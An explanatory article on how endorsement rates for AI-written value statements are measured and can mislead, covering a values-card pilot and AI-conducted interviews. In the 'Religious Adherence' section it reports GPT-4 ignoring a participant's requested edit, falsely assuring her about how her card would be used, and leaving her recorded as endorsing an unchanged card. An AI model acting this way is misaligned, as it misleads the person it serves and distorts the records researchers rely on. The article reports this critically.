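# How often people endorse value statements an AI wrote from their own responses

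## What it means to endorse a statement an AI wrote about you

A value statement is a short text in which an AI describes what a person cares about, based on that person's own responses. The AI is usually a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Several research projects generate these statements and ask each person whether theirs is right. Some aim to collect material for training AI systems on values that ordinary people recognise as their own. Others aim to interview more people than human interviewers could, to find wording that a divided group can accept, or to learn how much a chatbot can work out about someone from everyday conversation.

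All of these projects need to check whether the AI represented people accurately, and the person concerned is the obvious judge. So they report some version of an endorsement rate, the share of people who, when asked, say that a statement represents them. This rate counts answers to one particular question from the people who were still taking part when it was asked, so it is not an accuracy score, although it looks like one. Both the question and the people differ a good deal between projects.

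### From responses to a verdict

In the common procedure, a person answers questions or leaves a record, a model writes a statement from those answers or that record, and the person reviews the statement.

In one version, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), participants picked a contentious request that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a parent's question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering it. If a participant offered a slogan, the model could ask what good thing lay behind it, or ask for a story from their own life. From the answers it wrote a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things the person attends to when choosing. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied with it,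 and then moved on.

In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang had twenty people chat for about a month with a bot instructed to be a curious friend. The researchers asked nothing about values during these conversations. A model then inferred from the chat record what mattered to each person, and the participants went through the results in a long interview. According to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), users "interpret, accept, revise, or reject" what the AI concludes about them.

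A person who starts such a process can accept the statement as written, accept it after editing, reject it, or abandon the process. People can abandon it before the model has written anything or after seeing the statement. Some designs remove one of these options. If people can finish only with a text that satisfies them, those who dislike the text have to keep editing, give in, or leave, and nearly everyone who finishes will be counted as satisfied.

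Many studies use an agreement scale instead of a yes-or-no question, so the labels on the scale matter a great deal. In a survey after the process, Klingefjord and colleagues asked "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted 4 or above as agreement. The question includes cards the participant only voted for, and it doesn't measure whether the participant ever got to a card. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents a platform for AI-led interviews. Near the end of the chat, the AI interviewer asks how well the interview summarises the respondent's views, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well). Respondents are grading the whole conversation and have no separate statement to inspect.

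In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint" and offered seven answers from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", with "well" in the middle. They skewed the scale on purpose to separate people who generally agree with a text from people whose views it matches in detail. Someone who would choose 4 out of 5 in another study might choose "well" in this one, and so be counted as endorsing the statement there but as giving a middling answer here.

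In a blind choice, people instead pick between texts or profiles without knowing where each came from. Yun and colleagues showed participants pairs of charts of their values and revealed the labels only after they chose. One pair compared the chart from the participant's own questionnaire with the model's version, and the other pairs compared each of these with its opposite. The choice can also be open, so that people know which version is which. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph of opinion, edited an AI version until they were happy with it, and then said which of the two they preferred for communicating their view. Both methods measure a preference, so people can choose a poor description of themselves because the alternative is worse.

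Researchers usually ask people to vote on or rank group statements, which are single texts meant to represent several people. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a procedure in which members write their opinions, an AI drafts several statements, the group ranks them and criticises the winner, and the AI revises it. One AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, selects among its drafts by simulating an election over participants' rankings, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*. A ranking only compares the drafts with each other, so the top-ranked draft may be one that no member would call their own.

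### One set of answers, several rates

In this invented example, 100 people start an interview with an AI, and 10 leave before it writes a statement about them. The other 90 each see their statement above three buttons labeled "yes", "yes, with changes" and "no". Forty-eight press "yes", 24 press "yes, with changes" and edit the text, 8 press "no", and 10 close the page without pressing anything.

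| Share of whom? | An edited statement counts as a yes | Only an unedited statement counts |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 who pressed a button | 72 of 80 = 90% | 48 of 80 = 60% |
| The 90 who saw a statement | 72 of 90 = 80% | 48 of 90 = 53% |
| The 100 who started | 72 of 100 = 72% | 48 of 100 = 48% |

Every cell is arithmetically correct, and they run from 48% to 90%. There is also a second 90% in the data, which has nothing to do with endorsement: 90 of the 100 starters reached a statement. A project could truthfully report both figures, and a careless reader would take them for the same finding. The two combine with a third figure, the share of viewers who answered:

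share of starters who endorse = (share who reach a statement) × (share of those who answer) × (share of those who say yes)

With the invented numbers that is 90/100 × 80/90 × 72/80, or 72%.

Which column to use depends on how much people changed when they edited. One person may correct a word, while another replaces the central claim with its opposite. Suppose half of the 24 editors made light edits like the first and half made reversals like the second. Counting only the light edits as a yes gives 60 of 80, or 75%, a figure that isn't in the table and can only be found by reading the edits.

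The choice of row determines how missing people are treated. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), on AI help with gratitude writing, uses a "resolved acceptance rate", which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number accepted or rejected. It leaves out suggestions that writers neither accepted nor rejected. The rate is a reasonable way to describe writers' decisions, but it is not the share of all the AI's suggestions that they accepted. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) includes a similar caveat that its ratings come from people who finished and do not show whether those who dropped out felt the same way.

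In the invented data, 20 of the 100 people who started gave no verdict. The endorsement rate among all 100 would be 72% if those 20 had all said no and 92% if they had all said yes. Neither extreme is likely. But people who find the AI's account of them wrong or irritating have an extra reason to leave, so the true rate is probably below the 90% calculated without those 20.

Researchers who work with interviews had this problem long before language models. They send transcripts or findings back to participants for comment, which they call member checking. In *Member checking*, Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) describe interviewing 63 people with melanoma but posting their summary to only 50, because two had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses were unsure of the address for four. Their method includes recording who replied, so that readers can judge whether the answers come from one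 kind of participant.

### The discrimination gap

Take the most flattering cell of the table, the 90%. It still lacks a point of comparison, because nobody knows how many of those 80 people would have said yes to a statement about somebody else. A decoy supplies that: a text not derived from the person, which researchers present in the same way as the real one. The difference between the two results is the discrimination gap:

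discrimination gap = E(own) − E(decoy)

E(own) is the share of people who endorse the statement the model wrote from their responses, and E(decoy) is the share who endorse the decoy. Both shares must use the same question, answer options and denominator. If a study uses a scale, mean ratings replace the shares.

In the same invented example, the 80 people also see a decoy, which is a statement the model wrote for another participant. The two statements appear in random order, without labels, and with the same three buttons. Sixty-four people (80%) press one of the two yes buttons for the decoy, so the gap between the endorsement rates for people's own statements and the decoys is 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points. If only 16 people had accepted the decoy, the gap would have been 70 points, with the same 90% endorsement rate for their own statements.

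A ten-point gap between how often people endorse their own statement and how often they endorse a decoy can depend on only a few people. Suppose that, of 80 people, 60 endorse both texts, 12 endorse only their own, 4 endorse only the decoy and 4 endorse neither. The gap comes entirely from the 16 people who endorsed only one text: (12 − 4) / 80 = 10%. With so few of them, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 20 points.

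The size of the gap also depends on the decoy. An opposite profile, which inverts the person's values, is easy to reject, so a large gap against it shows only that people reject statements that contradict them. Another participant's statement is a harder test. It can be too hard if the participants share the same values, because they can then honestly and correctly endorse each other's statements, and a small gap doesn't show that they are gullible.

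Even if people endorse the real statement far more often than the decoys, it may not describe their values accurately. If a statement mentions someone's nursing job and their two dogs, they will pick it out from the decoys even if it is wrong about what they value in nursing. Decoys need to match the real statement in incidental detail, or the test measures whether people recognize facts about themselves.

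Geiecke and Jaravel use a different comparison, in which a random subset of respondents write their answers in plain text boxes and then rate how well their own text captures their views. This is a benchmark for the interview, but it can't replace a decoy because it doesn't show how people would rate text that had nothing to do with them.

### What a yes can mean

The projects hope that people endorse a statement because they recognize it as their own. But people can click the same button because they find the statement agreeable or close enough, or because they want to finish.

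Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how people come to accept AI-written text. The 19 participants had just written a short opinion piece on social media with an assistant that kept proposing sentences. The interviewers replayed each session so that the writer could explain every decision. The assistant was deliberately slanted, and a sentence in an essay is not a value statement, but the decision is similar because in both cases people choose whether to let a text speak for them. Most writers recalled accepting what they broadly agreed with. For some it was enough that the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Others accepted suggestions because they admired the prose, found it easier to check a sentence than to write one, or saw the suggestion as a default to modify later. Two came to trust the assistant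 enough to accept sentences without reading them to the end.

People also had mixed reasons for saying no. One writer called a suggestion "fine" but turned it down, preferring to put the point in their own way. It would be a mistake to count such a refusal as an error by the model.

The situation also puts pressure on people to agree. Saying yes usually ends the task, while saying no tends to lead to an edit box or more questions. Birt and colleagues note that participants may find it hard to disagree with a researcher's interpretation in front of the researcher, and cite the worry that patients accept a researcher's account as they accept a doctor's decision. No researcher is present when people fill in an online form, but in Geiecke and Jaravel's set-up the AI interviewer still asks people to grade it.

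People can also be wrong about themselves, or about what they said. Yun and colleagues separate perceived alignment from actual alignment because a persuasive explanation may lead someone to accept an inaccurate portrait. In the extreme case, a person endorses a statement that contradicts their earlier answers (a false acceptance) and may even defend it, which psychologists study as choice blindness.

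Finally, some statements are easier to accept than others, whoever reads them. A general statement such as "you value honesty and the people close to you" fits almost everyone. Hedges such as "often" or "tends to" allow for so many exceptions that people can recall little that would contradict the claim. Flattery gives people a reason to agree that has nothing to do with accuracy. Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's readiness to accept vague, mostly favourable descriptions as specific to them.

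Generality is the hardest of these to measure. Fish and colleagues wanted each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because they expected that letting several partial statements add up would produce "vague, inoffensive statements". A later work with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), includes a prompt that has a model grade a statement from 1, "entirely general", to 6, where it contains every specific detail of the person's opinion. That scale measures how much of one person's opinion the statement includes, which is slightly different from how many other people it would fit. A decoy, meaning a statement the model wrote for another participant, measures the second quantity directly, because the more people a statement fits, the more of them will accept it as their own.

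## The values card pilot

Klingefjord and colleagues ran their trial of values cards in 2023, with funding from OpenAI, and published the full paper in March 2024. Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, was meant to collect values from the public that a company could train a chatbot on and that the public would recognise as its own. They offer the endorsement figures as evidence that the result is legitimate, which is why several survey questions concern the process rather than the card.

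The pilot's 500 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample was matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

Only values belong on a card, and the paper defines a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is more than a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will want it to be open and to allow some intimacy. Only intimacy has to do with what the person cherishes, so only intimacy could go on a card. The format is also meant to separate people who use the same word for different things. Three people who value honesty would have different cards if one attends to the limits of their evidence, another to how a listener might misread them, and a third to whether the words feel true as they speak them. In a talk about the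 paper, Klingefjord told the audience to ignore a card's title and description, because the model generates them and the list underneath is what counts. Participants were not given this advice. They approved or rejected the whole card, and some may have judged it mostly by its title.

### From an opinion to a card

Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from a person asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants were then asked in the chat what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

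Most people answer that question with an opinion or a rule, so GPT-4 had instructions to look for the values behind it. It could ask about a rule's purpose, a personal story, what participants attend to in similar choices, or what someone they admire would attend to. Before writing anything, it was supposed to check that these things mattered to the person for their own sake. A separate prompt then turned the conversation into a card. By the authors' count, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

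Participants next saw cards from other people and selected the ones they thought wise for ChatGPT to apply. They also read three short stories by GPT-4 about a fictional person who used to live by one card and now lives by another, and said whether that person had become wiser. In one pair, the character moves from "Inspiring Discipline" in a child to "Igniting Curiosity". Where most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The finished map, called the moral graph, had 85 cards and 100 arrows. The session ended with a survey.

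### The "Religious Adherence" chat

The authors published one chat in full, which they present as an extreme case. They picked the participant whose first message a model had rated the most ideological of all those on the abortion question. The chat is still the best evidence available on what happened between the interview and the "yes".

She began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. Asked for a personal story, she quoted the commandment against killing. Asked again, she recalled a pregnancy scare in college, when she was already a Christian. She wrote that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. In response to further questions, she said that her faith had matured since, that she now thinks of how others would feel, that she had been scared and worried, and that the Bible gives guidance for nearly any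 circumstance.

After she sent seven messages, the model produced a card titled "Religious Adherence". According to its summary, ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists situations where those beliefs guide decisions, "feelings of loyalty and blessing" when adhering to them, actions that align with them, and the consequences of not adhering.

The card only partly reflects what she wrote. The words "loyalty" and "blessing" appear nowhere in her messages. The card leaves out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings, which she had volunteered. It also replaces her references to Jesus, God and the Bible with the generic phrase "religious beliefs".

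She noticed the last change immediately. She first answered "Yes exactly", but only as long as the person is a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. This was a precise request for an edit, and adding the word "Christian" to the summary would have mostly met it. The model didn't change the card. It told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, and asked whether, given that, she was satisfied with it as it was.

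She said no. She could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion.

The model then asked whether the card reflected her values if they considered only her own interactions with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the model thanked her for submitting her value. The card's text had not changed since she first objected to it.

The model also misinformed her about how her card would be used. *OpenAI x DFT*, the October 2023 report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the trial, describes the goal as a single model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures, tuned on values with broad consensus. Cards went into a shared graph for that purpose. The participant was right to worry about what "Religious Adherence" would mean for a Buddhist, but the interviewer talked her out of the worry with a false assurance.

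The paper treats the chat as a success. It says the process found what she really attends to, and that her card was already far less ideological than her opening message. The card ended up in a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", asks ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with their faith, and their conscience. This is progress if the aim is wording that many people can share, but it moves away from what she asked for, because a Buddhist has a personal relationship with a faith too.

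This participant reached a card, so she counts toward the 97%. Asked about the card as written, she said yes with a condition, then no, then yes with the same condition. Her response could be recorded strictly as a rejection, or leniently as an endorsement with an edit that nobody made. The paper doesn't include her answers to the closing survey. One chat can't show how common such cases were, but they could arise because participants edited the card in conversation with the model that had written it, and the model could respond to an objection with an easier question.

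### Cards first written for someone else

Many participants endorsed a card that GPT-4 had written from another person's answers. Participants had to share cards because a graph with a separate card for each person would have almost no overlap and nothing to compare. The pilot therefore used a pool of canonical cards, which started out empty. When a participant finished the interview, the model wrote a card for them but didn't show it at once. Software first searched the pool for cards with similar lists, ignoring titles and summaries. A model then judged whether any of the near matches expressed the same value.

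The written criteria for a match were strict. People following either card would have to attend to exactly the same things, and each card's author would have to feel that the other card fully captured what they care about. The cards also had to be about equally detailed, and both authors would have to see any remaining difference as an oversight. If the model found a match, the participant saw the canonical card and said how well it represented them. Otherwise, the new card joined the pool.

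Of the participants they asked, 95% felt that the deduplicated card represented them well. The authors expected to reach 99% with further adjustments.

The paper doesn't report how many people received a card this way, but its totals allow a rough estimate. If 97% of 500 people reached a card, that is 485 people, and the final graph had 85 cards. Assuming each person contributed one card and there were no others, 400 of the 485, or more than four in five, ended up sharing a card first written for somebody else. Some of them may not have seen that card during their session. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 plan for the trial, included continuing to merge similar cards in the background, so some people probably approved their own text and had it merged into another card later. Cards were also shared within a smaller group in the paper, the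 60 participants who mentioned in their chats having had or considered an abortion. They produced 20 distinct cards, and about 13 of them (22%) had the same one, "Informed Autonomy".

A large share of these participants judged a values card written from the words of someone else whom the model considered equivalent. The trial's endorsement rates therefore don't only measure how often people endorse statements an AI wrote from their own words.

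A canonical card falls between a person's own statement and a decoy. It comes from another participant's answers, but the model selects it for its resemblance to this participant's card. The 95% could mean that the matching works very well, or that the cards are broad enough for most people to accept one on a nearby theme. To tell these apart and measure a discrimination gap, the researchers would have had to show some people a canonical card that the model had judged a poor match, chosen from the 84 others in the pool.

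The designers regarded breadth as an advantage, which is some reason to take the second reading seriously. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 plan, people of different ideologies can more easily embrace the same card when the model writes the text. "Religious Adherence" is an example. This also makes 99% an odd target, because the easiest way to get more people to accept a shared card is to make it vaguer. The matching criteria guard against this by requiring equal detail, but a model applied them, and the only human check reported was asking the participants.

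### What each percentage is a share of

The trial produced four headline figures, all between 89% and 97%, and it is easy to run them together.

| Result | What people answered | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| 97% reached a card | Nothing; the researchers counted cards | Participants in the trial |
| 95% felt a deduplicated card represented them well | How well the card represents what they care about (exact wording not in the paper) | "Our users", presumably those who had a canonical card |
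| 89.1% felt well represented | Closest published question: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" | People who answered the closing survey |
| 89% thought their card's position was fair | Whether their value ended up in a fair position in the graph | Participants who saw their card between two neighbours |

The 97% is a completion rate. It would be the same if everyone had hated their card.

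Besides the problem with its wording, it is unclear when participants gave the ratings behind the 95%. The paper says the matches were run past participants "after the process", but a few lines later it says participants rated the canonical card immediately on seeing it. A person in the middle of the chat still has a task to finish, while a person at the end has already voted on cards and read stories about becoming wiser.

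The 89.1% who "felt well represented by the process" is the figure most likely to be quoted, because it appears in the abstract. It can't be a share of exactly 500 people, since 445 of 500 would be 89.0% and 446 would be 89.2%. The same is true of the 70.3% who agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. Either some participants were left out of these percentages or the sample was not exactly 500, and the authors don't report how many people answered the survey. If the survey went only to people who had reached a card, and all of them answered, then about 86% of all participants (0.97 × 0.891) felt represented.

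The question's wording matters more than the missing handful, because it also covers cards that participants only voted for. The voting screen showed six cards, and people voted for a little over 38% of the cards they saw, or two or three each. The typical respondent was therefore rating their own card together with the ones they had chosen a few minutes earlier, and would find it hard to say that those did not express what they care about. Someone lukewarm about their own card could honestly answer 4 out of 5 because of the others.

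Klingefjord and colleagues also used this question to test whether ideologues felt misrepresented. They used a prompt to score each participant's first message for ideology, then sorted the messages into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological. The groups gave similar average answers, which is mildly reassuring because a person who arrives with a slogan might resent seeing it turned into something gentler. But nearly nine in ten people agreed with the question, so there was little variation for ideology to explain. According to the 2023 report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, Republicans endorsed the values more strongly than Democrats did.

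That report also makes a bolder claim, that people felt the cards represented what they care about even better than their own earlier answers in the chat. If it holds up, this is the most interesting result of the trial, because it compares the AI's account of a person's values with the person's own. The institute doesn't explain how it asked about this or give a percentage.

The paper describes the fourth figure, 89%, in three different ways. According to the results section, the researchers showed participants their own card and two neighbours from the final graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. According to the abstract, 89% thought the final moral graph was fair, even if their value had not come out as the wisest. According to an appendix, the researchers asked only people whose card had lost to a wiser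 one, and 89% endorsed the winning card over their own.

These descriptions can't all be of the same question. A person may think that a vote was fair, and that losing it was fair, while still preferring the losing side, so agreement in the first sense is much weaker than in the third. The first version also counts people whose card did well, who have no reason to complain, while the third leaves them out. The results section has the most detail about what people saw, so its version is probably the accurate one. If so, the 89% measures whether people accepted a ranking when they knew how it had been produced. It isn't evidence that participants gave up their own value for a better one, although the appendix and the paper's discussion of whether humans could check the moral reasoning of a far more capable AI both use it that way.

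It is also unclear which version of the graph participants saw, because the graph was not final until the last participant had voted. Either the researchers went back to people later, in which case the 89% covers only those who returned, or participants saw the graph as it stood when they finished. The August plan was to show the graph on the last screen, and only to people whose card was already part of it.

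### The comparison with Pol.is

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two deliberations on Pol.is, an online tool on which people submit short comments and vote on each other's. Each had a new sample of 300 people, also representative of the United States. One repeated an exercise from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic researchers used Pol.is to collect principles from the public for training a model. It used the prompt "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and the first 25 of that exercise's starting comments. The other asked the abortion question, and its starting comments were the first 25 opening messages from the card trial's chats.

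Participants in all three groups answered follow-up questions. Moral Graph Elicitation did best on every question the authors considered relevant, including whether people's values expressed what they care about and whether they trusted the process.

The second deliberation is the better control. It started with roughly what card participants had typed before the interviewer did any work, so it compares voting on raw opinions with having a conversation about one's own. It is decent evidence that people prefer the conversation, with separate samples of a reasonable size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the card. Pol.is users mostly vote on other people's comments and don't receive a written description of their values, so a question about the values they "submitted and voted for" refers to something less substantial. The card participants had also spent a quarter of an hour with an interviewer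 that thanked them for sharing and kept asking what mattered to them. People may rate that experience highly whatever text it produces. Separating the effect of the interview from that of the card would require a decoy card.

The topics also differed. Card participants chose which of the three questions to discuss, while everyone in the second Pol.is group was assigned abortion and couldn't choose another topic, such as homework.

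### Votes on cards from other questions

The voting screen showed each participant some cards from chats about the question they had chosen and some from chats about the other two. If cards were tied to the question that had prompted them, people should have voted mostly for cards from their own question. They voted for those cards 38.2% of the times they saw one, and for cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time.

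The paper presents this as evidence that cards generalise to new moral situations, but the way the software chose the cards weakens that evidence. It collected the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by how close they were to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. If a participant had picked the homework question, a card that made sense only for requests about weapons would probably not have made the top six. The cards shown from other questions would already have resembled something the participant had said about homework. Equal voting rates among the cards shown are therefore compatible with a pool in which many cards fit only one situation.

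Whether a card transfers between situations is also separate from whether it fits many people. A card about consulting the Bible before a hard decision applies to homework, abortion and most other things, but only for some people. A card about getting a frightened teenager to a trusted adult would win wide agreement but apply to few situations. The 38% figures are about transfer between situations, and are little evidence of whether people would accept cards that weren't written for them.

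Participants passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, even though the software had sorted these for closeness to their own, which suggests the cards were not so bland that everyone would accept all of them. The difference between this pilot's 38% and the 95% for canonical cards is not a discrimination gap, because participants were asked different questions. The 95% is for whether one card represents the participant, and the 38% is for which of six cards are wise for ChatGPT to apply. People choosing from a list feel free to leave most of it, and a person can think a card is true of themselves but wrong for a chatbot.

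### What the trial left out, and what came after

The biggest omission is a decoy: no participant rated a card that the researchers expected them to reject.

The institute released code and an export of the graph, and described its data on participants' contributions as open, but neither the paper nor the 2023 report includes how many people edited their card, or how heavily. Even a tally of edits might mislead, because it could miss people who wanted changes. In the "Religious Adherence" chat, the participant asked for a change twice but the card never changed, so a log of edits would be empty and she would appear to have accepted the first draft.

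The participants were also paid and had nothing at stake in the result. The Meaning Alignment Institute warned in 2023 that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked. Approving a card as a summary of a pleasant conversation is easier than approving it as an instruction to a chatbot that one's children use, and the one participant whose chat is public balked at the latter.

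*Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), argues that when a text grows out of a long dialogue with an AI, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. The paper applies this criticism to unstructured text and offers values cards as part of the remedy. The cards' structure does help to exclude slogans, but it doesn't settle who supplied the contents, as the "loyalty and blessing" on one card shows. The institute's own figure that 71% of participants found the process clarifying doesn't settle this either. People may have discovered what they cared about all along, or the interview may have given them a new account of it that they liked.

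A second run with part of the procedure changed could help show how the results change with the process. One commenter on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* asked whether the researchers had data on this. The paper has none apart from the comparison with Pol.is.

The institute's 2023 report proposes a bigger trial, with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world, at a cost of about $50,000 for recruitment and computing. Later work took a different approach. *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, describes generating synthetic data, training an open model on it and paying workers to evaluate that model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its funded projects. In a synthetic graph a model supplies the values, so there are no participants to ask whether a card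 reflects their own. The institute's posts from 2025 and early 2026 are about AI intermediaries in markets, a social app that needs testers, and the character of AI models, and none of them announces a new survey of values cards. Edelman and colleagues used the 2023 trial as their worked example in December 2025.

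## AI interviews in which respondents rate whether their views were captured

Nobody in the values card pilot rated a text that was entirely their own, so its 89.1% has no baseline. Geiecke and Jaravel have such a baseline for one of their topics. Their AI interviewer, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, covered subjects from the meaning of life to the causes of inflation. In some studies people graded the conversation from 1 to 4. In others they graded a summary the model had just written, which, unlike the conversation, makes claims about the person that can be right or wrong.

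### What the respondents graded

In August 2024, the study of meaning in life randomly assigned 466 Americans from Prolific to either the AI interview or the text boxes. The interview group answered up to about 30 questions, then rated how well the interview summed up what gave them a sense of meaning, without seeing a written summary. A rating of 3 meant "well" and 4 meant "very well".

One respondent, who agreed to let the researchers publish her transcript, finds meaning in raising her children to be kind and in her job at a detox and rehabilitation facility. She gave the interview a 4. She had only her own answers and the interviewer's questions and comments, such as "That's admirable", to look back on. Some of the comments made claims about her. When she described her children playing with a lonely child at the park, the interviewer replied that seeing them live by her values seemed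 to affirm her role as a parent. This is close to a value statement, but the same message also asked how she taught those values, so she answered that question and didn't say whether she agreed with the claim.

The interviews with 422 French voters (442 in the slides by Geiecke and Jaravel), held days before the first round of the June 2024 election, used the same kind of question about "our interview so far". In the study of 107 Americans' education and career choices, the model had instructions to write a detailed summary and ask how well that summary described the person's reasons. The prompt for the interviews on inflation, held by voice in January 2025, also asks for a summary and then a grade, but that study's results table describes the grade as being for the interview.

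In Social Science Space's *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale* (2024), the researchers write that respondents felt the AI "captured their thoughts well", but give no ratings. The article discusses the studies of meaning, voting and careers together, although only the career respondents had a summary to grade.

### How people grade their own words

People in the text-box group graded what they had written themselves, and their average was 3.45. The interview group gave their interviews 3.58.

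An average is hard to compare with an endorsement rate, but the published figures allow a rough conversion. Let d be the number of points by which a grade falls short of 4. Grades of 3 and 4 have a d of 1 and 0, and for both of these d² equals d, so only the lower grades contribute to this difference:

mean of d² − mean of d = 2 × (share of 2s) + 6 × (share of 1s)

For the people who graded their own text, the mean of d is 0.55. The standard error is 0.039 with 255 people, so the standard deviation is about 0.62 and the mean of d² is about 0.69. The mean of d² is therefore about 0.14 higher than the mean of d, which means at most about 7% of these people chose a 1 or a 2. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to each study and allows for rounding.

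| Study | People | What they graded | Average | Share choosing 3 or 4 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning in life, text boxes | 255 | Their own text | 3.45 | 92–98% |
| Meaning in life, interview | 211 | The conversation | 3.58 | 90–97% |
| French voters | 422 | The conversation | 3.31 | 86–95% |
| Education and career | 107 | A summary by the model | 3.78 | About 100% |
| Inflation | 363 | A summary by the model, going by the prompt | 3.60 | 84–95% |

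When people judge words that are entirely their own, well over 90% say the words describe them well or very well. One would therefore expect an endorsement rate in the nineties even if the AI had contributed nothing.

In Anthropic's pilot of Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which its model Claude conducts the interviews, about 97% of the 1,250 participants felt that the tool had captured their thoughts accurately. The wording and scale differ from Geiecke and Jaravel's, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful. But 97% is within the range for people grading their own paragraphs, so it is weak evidence that the tool understood anyone especially well.

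People graded the interviews 0.13 points higher than the text-box group graded their own text, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.25. The grades probably reflect how much people managed to say, since a person's own text is unlikely to misreport their views but can leave things out. People averaged 460 words in the interviews and 190 in the text box. The interviews may also have helped people think, since 52% of the interview group said they could clearly pinpoint sources of meaning in their lives, compared with 41% of the text-box group.

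The AI-written summaries have no such control. The career summaries received the highest average rating, but nobody in that study rated a summary they had written themselves. The text-box group in the meaning study could easily have rated both their own text and a model's summary of it, which would have shown directly how much people feel is lost or gained when a model rewords what they wrote.

The averages in the table are also not fully comparable. On the French scale, a 2 meant that the interview described the person's views "adequately", while on the American scale it meant "partially". A French voter who was content with the interview could reasonably choose a 2 and then be counted as dissatisfied in the last column. Nobody graded a summary and a conversation on the same topic, so the high score for career summaries may only mean that people find it easier to explain a career choice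 than a vote against a party.

### Who is missing from the grades

Geiecke and Jaravel don't report how many people dropped out of the interviews. Dropout may have been higher in the interview group of the meaning study, where 211 people completed the interview and 255 completed the text boxes. If each person had an equal chance of being in either group, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The difference could be due to chance, or the researchers may not have aimed for equal groups. But if the interview group also began with 255 people, and the 44 who left would have given the interview an average rating below about 2.8, the interview's advantage over people's own text would disappear.

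The AI interviewer had instructions to end the chat if a respondent gave two answers that might indicate depression, and the respondent then saw links to mental health resources. This was a sensible precaution, but some of the people who struggled most to say what made their lives meaningful may never have reached the rating question. Respondents who wrote in text boxes instead were not cut off this way.

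The career study sampled 107 people, but at least 29 are missing from the question about which interviewer they would prefer in future. It reports that 35.90% preferred an AI, 15.38% a human, and 48.72% didn't mind. Those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 107, but they fit 28, 12 and 38 out of 78, or half of each out of 39. The summary grades could have a similar gap. In the inflation study, 45 transcripts have no grade for a known reason, a technical fault that cut off the model's output. That fault probably didn't select for unhappy respondents.

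Some respondents in paid online samples also give ratings that are weak evidence of whether an interview captured their views. Geiecke and Jaravel noticed signs that some respondents were using language models to answer, and that others only wanted to finish quickly. They tried to remove those who seemed to be using language models.

### A good interview and a correct statement

Respondents liked the AI interviewer. In the meaning study, 43% would choose an AI again and 19% would choose a human. Several explained that they could be honest without feeling judged. As in the card pilot, their ratings of how well the AI captured their views may partly reflect how much they liked being listened to.

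The researchers also asked sociology PhD students to evaluate transcripts. In one exercise, the students gave the AI interviewer an average of 2.95 out of 5, where 3 meant an average human expert working by text chat. In another, they compared interviews with text-box answers and found the interview more informative in 75% of comparisons. In both exercises, the students were judging how well the AI asked questions. In their slides, Geiecke and Jaravel list "no ground truth" as the key challenge in assessing such interviews. That is fair, but a third person can provide a weaker check by reading the transcript and judging whether the model's account of it is right.

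In the meaning study, the researchers checked one kind of model output against human labels. The model labelled each transcript by which activities the person named as a major source of meaning, and two research assistants independently labelled 38 of the transcripts. Across twelve activities, the model's labels had an average correlation of 0.63 with the assistants' labels, compared with 0.75 between the two assistants. The model's correlation with each assistant was 0.92 for pets but slightly negative for volunteering, so its volunteering labels were useless, at least in this small sample.

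None of the respondents saw those labels. If they had, they might have corrected the bad ones or agreed with them anyway.

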